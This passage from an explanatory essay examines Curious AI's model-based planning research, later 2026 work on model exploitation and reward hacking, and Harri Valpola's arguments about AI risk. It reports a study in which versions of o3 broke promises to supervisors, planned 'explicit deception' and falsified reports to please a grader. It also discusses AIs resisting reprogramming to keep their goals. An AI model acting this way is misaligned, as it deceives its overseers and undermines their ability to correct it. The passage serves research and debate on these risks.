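The two versions can push a plan in opposite directions. Suppose that all familiar values are either −3 or 3, equally often, and that the noise has a variance of 1. Given 0.1, an ideal denoiser returns 0.87, correctly moving the value towards 3. The squared change is 0.60 at 0.1 but zero at 0, where −3 and 3 are equally likely and the denoiser returns 0. A planner that lowers this penalty in small steps therefore moves from 0.1 to 0, a value that never occurs in the data, even with a perfect DAE. This could matter in practice because the average of two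 good plans can be a very bad plan, as when one plan steps with the left foot and the other with the right.

The plain penalty worked on these tasks, but the experiments don't show that planners can't exploit it or that modelling a gradient is why it worked. The only other density model in the paper's comparisons is a simple bell curve fitted to the past states and actions, which helped for a few episodes and then limited progress on Half-cheetah.

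Boney, Kannala and Ilin, who co-wrote the paper, soon revised the method in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019). They call the earlier use of the DAE with gradient-free search "not accurate", since the denoising error doesn't measure how improbable a plan is. They also cite findings that estimating the gradient directly is not robust, which is nearly the reverse of the earlier claim. They instead use a network that estimates energy, which is high where data are rare. In the example above, an accurate energy estimate would be high at 0.

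The change made little difference to the main result. On the Half-cheetah models trained with PETS, the energy penalty scored 13,052 and the DAE penalty 12,967. The new method kept predictions closer to reality and learned faster from scratch, with the ant walking reasonably after 3.3 minutes of simulated experience. But it fell behind PETS later in training, and the three researchers again suspected a lack of exploration. Boney's doctoral thesis, *Sample-Efficient Methods for Real-World Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), credits both penalties with "rapid initial learning" and makes no larger claim for them.

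### Exploration and the claim to have solved planning

Curious AI had already worked on exploration. Di Palo and Valpola (2018), in *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization*, used an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and treated a poor reproduction as a sign that the input was unfamiliar. Their planner avoided unfamiliar plans when performing a task and sought them out when collecting data. With the same amount of data, this reduced the forward model's prediction error from 44.8 to 26.2 on a simulated industrial process, from 10.3 to 7.6 on a simulated drone and from 7.5 to 6.4 on a simulated four-legged robot. The 2019 paper mentions this work but leaves exploration out of its scope, so it doesn't show whether alternating between avoiding and seeking unfamiliar plans would have helped on Half-cheetah after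 the tenth episode.

In 2017 Valpola told WIRED that "we have solved the problem" of planning. Two years later he and his co-authors listed six problems that remained in complex environments:

- The search can get stuck on a poor plan when every plan between it and a better one is worse.
- The planner ignores whatever happens after the end of its plan.
- The planner assumes that it will never look again before the plan ends, which can make it too cautious when outcomes are uncertain.
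- The machine may never discover a better way of acting, because its model has no data on it.
- Cameras and microphones produce too much data to predict in full.
- Real systems change, while every environment in the tests stayed the same.

Valpola's 2017 statement was wrong about planning in general, and the last problem on the list would have come up immediately at any working refinery or paper mill. He may have meant something narrower, perhaps that the company had found a way to stop planners from exploiting errors in their models. Even that would have been an overstatement, given what its researchers wrote about the DAE in 2019.

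### Planning with learned models in 2026

Researchers now often call a forward model a world model, and many such models learn from images. *CriticJEPA* (2026) lists V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel among those that can be used to plan towards a goal shown in a picture. They predict a compressed description of the scene instead of every pixel, which partly solves the fifth problem on Curious AI's list.

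Model exploitation is still common. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested DINO-WM on a task in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The cross-entropy method's plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted better and better results. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and search method they tried, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved.

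They also tried to detect the bad plans by measuring how unfamiliar the predicted states were. On the door task, the best such score was barely better than guessing, because the search had already found plans whose predicted endings looked normal. Any penalty based on familiarity could fail in the same way. However, these scores assessed predicted states or actions separately, whereas Curious AI's DAE assessed both together and might have detected an action that didn't fit its predicted result.

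Tian and colleagues based their remedy on that kind of mismatch. A small network estimates which actions produced the predicted states, and the planner penalizes a plan whose actions differ from those estimates. This check raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. With replanning, and with each search stopped after ten rounds, the cross-entropy method reached 88% without the check, which added only one percentage point. The check also reduced success on some tasks where exploitation was rare, in one case from 67% to 52%. Faulty training data caused much of the trouble on the door task by making the model underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent. Correcting the data raised success to 82% without any penalty.

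A mathematical result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that no penalty of this sort will remove the problem entirely. The paper calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy, or way of acting, above another when the real ranking is the reverse. It proves that, in any sufficiently rich set of policies, every model that ranks them at all differently from reality is exploitable, even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies. It also proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure of what its designers want.

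The theorem proves that a misleading pair of policies exists, which doesn't mean that a planner will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. Take rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

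H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H only to 101. Long plans therefore need either extremely accurate models or some other protection.

One such protection is to combine several models, as PETS did. *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers's 2026 master's thesis at Delft, averages the predictions of several forward models over plans of different lengths. When recalculating its training targets, the method lowers the scores of plans on which the models disagree. It set new records on difficult simulated tasks, including controlling a humanoid robot. Lowering the scores too much made a simulated dog run worse, much as the DAE penalty limited performance on Half-cheetah. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps a robot's planner close to the actions of a policy that already works reasonably well, and reports that this reduces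 exploitation but does not eliminate it.

Some failures don't involve exploitation. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) cites work in which the cross-entropy method, with a limited number of tries, failed even with a perfect model. Other failures occur because the model is wrong and needs new data. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that learned to miss a cube with its gripper because the model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm anyway. The researchers ran the planner, retrained the model on the failed attempts, and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. Curious AI's planner also retrained its forward model after every episode, but the DAE penalty kept it from making many of the mistakes it could have learned from.

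## Valpola's public claims about AI risk and general intelligence

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an extremely capable planner with a trivial goal. A factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI improves the factory, takes over other factories, and eventually turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including whatever people need to stay alive. It harms people because they are using material that could become paperclips, not out of malice.

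Valpola rejected this scenario in his 2017 interview with WIRED. His argument has three steps:

- An AI would have to be extremely intelligent to take over the world.
- An AI that intelligent would have a good model of what people think and want.
- It would therefore know that nobody who asks for paperclips wants the world destroyed, and it would not act on such a foolish reading of the request.

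In the part of the interview quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation biography, Valpola said that the AI his company was building would have a good model of "what we humans are thinking" as well as of how to make paperclips. He then mentioned the age-old problem of how to lead a good life and said, "I think AI will understand this problem."

### How much a dangerous AI would understand

Valpola is probably right that an AI would need great intelligence to take over the world while people tried to stop it, but an AI could cause smaller disasters with far less. In Curious AI's reactor test, the planner without a penalty pushed the pressure past its limit using a model of only ten measurements and three valves.

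An AI that could outwit people would probably also understand them well, since it would have to predict who might switch it off and how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a system could be superintelligent without reasoning well in every domain, so a machine that is brilliant at engineering might still understand people very poorly. But people could trick or outmanoeuvre a machine with a weakness that large, so this exception only slightly weakens Valpola's argument.

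### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The argument is weakest where it moves from what an AI knows to what it does. Some stories about dangerous AI do depend on a misunderstanding. Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, compares powerful AI to a genie that grants a wish such as "make my home eco-friendly" with unintended consequences. A machine that understood what the wisher meant, and aimed to provide it, would avoid this. But in Bostrom's example, the machine's only fundamental goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and it may pursue that goal while knowing that people hate the result.

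Curious AI's planner illustrates the difference because its forward model and reward function are separate. Suppose the forward model predicts people's reactions perfectly. Plan A would make a thousand paperclips and please the factory owner, while plan B would make a billion and horrify everyone. If the reward is the number of paperclips, plan B scores higher, even though the model correctly predicts the horror. The planner would choose plan A only if the reward function also counted what people want, and improving the forward model would not change the reward function.

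A good model of people could even make such a planner more dangerous. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. One is to keep operating. Another is to keep the present goal, because a machine built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone reprograms it to make staples. A planner with a good model of its owner would be able to predict when the owner was about to intervene.

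Bostrom's more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He compares the thesis with David Hume's view that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On Hume's view, an AI could completely understand the problem of the good life that Valpola mentioned and have no interest in it.

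The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth will be moved by it. Bostrom replies that a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths in that way, or it might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

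Valpola's best reply is that the thesis concerns what is possible, while he was predicting what people would build. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary, stresses that Bostrom's claim is about how a superintelligent AI "could be" programmed. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal. Nobody is trying to build a paperclip maximiser, but a company might build a machine whose goal is to do what people want, and which uses its model of people to work out what that is. Wolchover describes research by the computer scientist Stuart Russell along these lines. Valpola's argument works for such a machine, since understanding people better would make it behave better.

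That reply moves the difficulty to building the machine. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, which defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. That range includes good goals, but also many others, and Bostrom thinks simple goals like counting paperclips would be easier to build in than human values. Developers therefore need a training method that reliably makes a machine act on what it knows people want, and Valpola's argument assumes such a method.

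### Evidence from a language model's training

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published a test of whether present methods do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each answer. Such a model might learn to do what people want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what people want.

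The researchers therefore made up disagreements. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which, for example, the grader rewards one way of building a list in the programming language Python and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, and gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their measure is

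grader gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it uses that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

If the first figure is 70% and the second is 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would be in users' favour. A model with only a general bias toward one style will use it equally often in both cases, so the bias cancels out.

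The team applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

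A preference for one kind of Python code is harmless, but the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also covers honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then cannot finish its task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses this. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

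| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken promises about as often before the extra training, so the documents did not cause this behavior. In one example the researchers picked, the model noted in its written reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then concluded that the grader would fail an honest answer, because the program's tests would fail, and called its own plan "explicit deception". The early and late versions differed similarly in a second test, where the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

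This is good evidence against the last step of Valpola's argument. The model could state what its developers wanted but did something else. The results also support his expectation that capable AI would model people's wishes, since the late version reasoned about them in some detail.

Højmark and colleagues also made three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it was trained to please. All three started with the same knowledge and abilities, so this is a small practical example of a goal changing while intelligence stays much the same. The training was least successful for the copy meant to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks, as the original model had. The researchers caution that such brief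 training probably instils surface habits rather than deep preferences.

None of this shows that o3 is a paperclip maximiser. The main evidence comes from one training run, the tasks were short, and the growth in the gap was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of programming tasks. These versions had not been through safety training, which might have changed the result. Valpola could also point to the 9%, because the late version nearly always kept its word when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. A grader that always rewarded what people really want would presumably produce good behaviour for as long as it was monitoring the model. But Valpola claimed that intelligence itself would keep an AI from doing something foolish and destructive, and here the good behaviour depended on the grader.

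### Social machines and an "internet of minds"

Valpola gave a TEDxHelsinki talk called *Can we build human-like AI? Should we?*, and his other public statements suggest that he would answer yes to both. He said that "by building more human-like AI, we are allowing humans to be more human," and he looked forward to an "internet of minds" and to AIs that would be social and moral. SHIFT's account of his ideas in 2018 describes a more practical version, a large network of collaborating AI coworkers that would take over mundane tasks and leave people free for more important ones.

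Valpola sometimes suggested that good behaviour would take more than intelligence. He told WIRED that the first wave of AI needed programmers and the second needed data scientists, and that in the third, "the more moral you are the better". He presumably meant that people would teach these machines partly by example, as they do children. SHIFT also reports that he was optimistic provided that people guide the development of AI in the right direction. This position is more defensible than the argument about paperclips but less reassuring, because a machine's morals then depend on how well it is taught, whether by people or by a grader like o3's.

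Making AI more human-like might help if human motives came with human abilities. Bostrom says a machine copied directly from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, but he warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Curious AI took ideas from the brain but did not copy one. It trained networks to remove noise and predict measurements, and there is no obvious reason why this should produce a conscience. Human-like social skills would not guarantee good motives either, since many people with excellent social skills use them to cheat others.

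In 2018 Valpola told Koskenlaakso that the company's system, when scaled up, "may allow the automation of human knowledge work". If a machine did all the work of an accountant whose job is mostly routine, the accountant could be freed for more interesting work, as promised, or left without a job. In another 2018 article in which Valpola appears, ThisisFINLAND quotes Maria Ritola, the Finnish co-founder of the startup Iris AI, on the need to understand and manage a big shift in job markets. In his statements from that time, Valpola said much more about the tasks people would be rid of than about how they would earn a living.

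### From "several decades" to "already here"

According to the same ThisisFINLAND article, machines may need several decades to surpass human intelligence. This is the magazine's wording, but it very likely reflects Valpola's view, because it comes just before his prediction that digital coworkers would arrive much sooner.

Eight years later he made a much bolder claim as the guest in the first episode of a Finnish-language podcast series on the history and future of AI. According to Aalto University's *New podcast explores Finnish contributions to artificial intelligence*, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. AGI usually means a machine that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. He also talked about the challenges of robotics and about how to distribute the benefits of AI evenly, a subject largely missing from his earlier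 statements. According to Aalto University's page for the series, he also discussed his careers as a robotics entrepreneur and at Apple.

Valpola probably shortened his forecast a great deal between the two statements, as many people in the field have done. Someone who expected machines to take several decades to overtake people would hardly have expected AGI within eight years. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, though, since a machine could be general without surpassing people at everything. Valpola's prediction about coworkers has held up well, given that the models in the o3 study could already write programs and use software tools by themselves.

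System 2 AI, his present company, is more reserved about what AI can do. Its website states that most systems "still learn in fixed phases" and rarely improve through experience. People constantly learn on the job, and the digital coworker was supposed to do so too. Valpola may think that a machine can count as generally intelligent without this ability, in which case his claim about AGI is weaker than it sounds. System 2 AI also has a reason to emphasise that other systems lack continual learning, because it sells it.

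If AGI has arrived, Valpola would have to count models like o3, or their successors, among the intelligent machines he had in mind in 2017. The experiments on o3 would then test his argument about paperclips, which was only a prediction when he made it.

On his personal website, Valpola now describes Curious AI in modest terms, writing that it and ZenRobotics "commercialised the results" of research groups he had led at Aalto University. He doesn't mention a computer that can imagine, or machines that understand how to lead a good life. This modest description predates the company's sale, since the Lifeboat Foundation biography, written while he was still chief executive, describes the two companies in almost the same words. Valpola seems to have had a plain account of the company and a visionary one at the same time, and he gave WIRED the visionary one.
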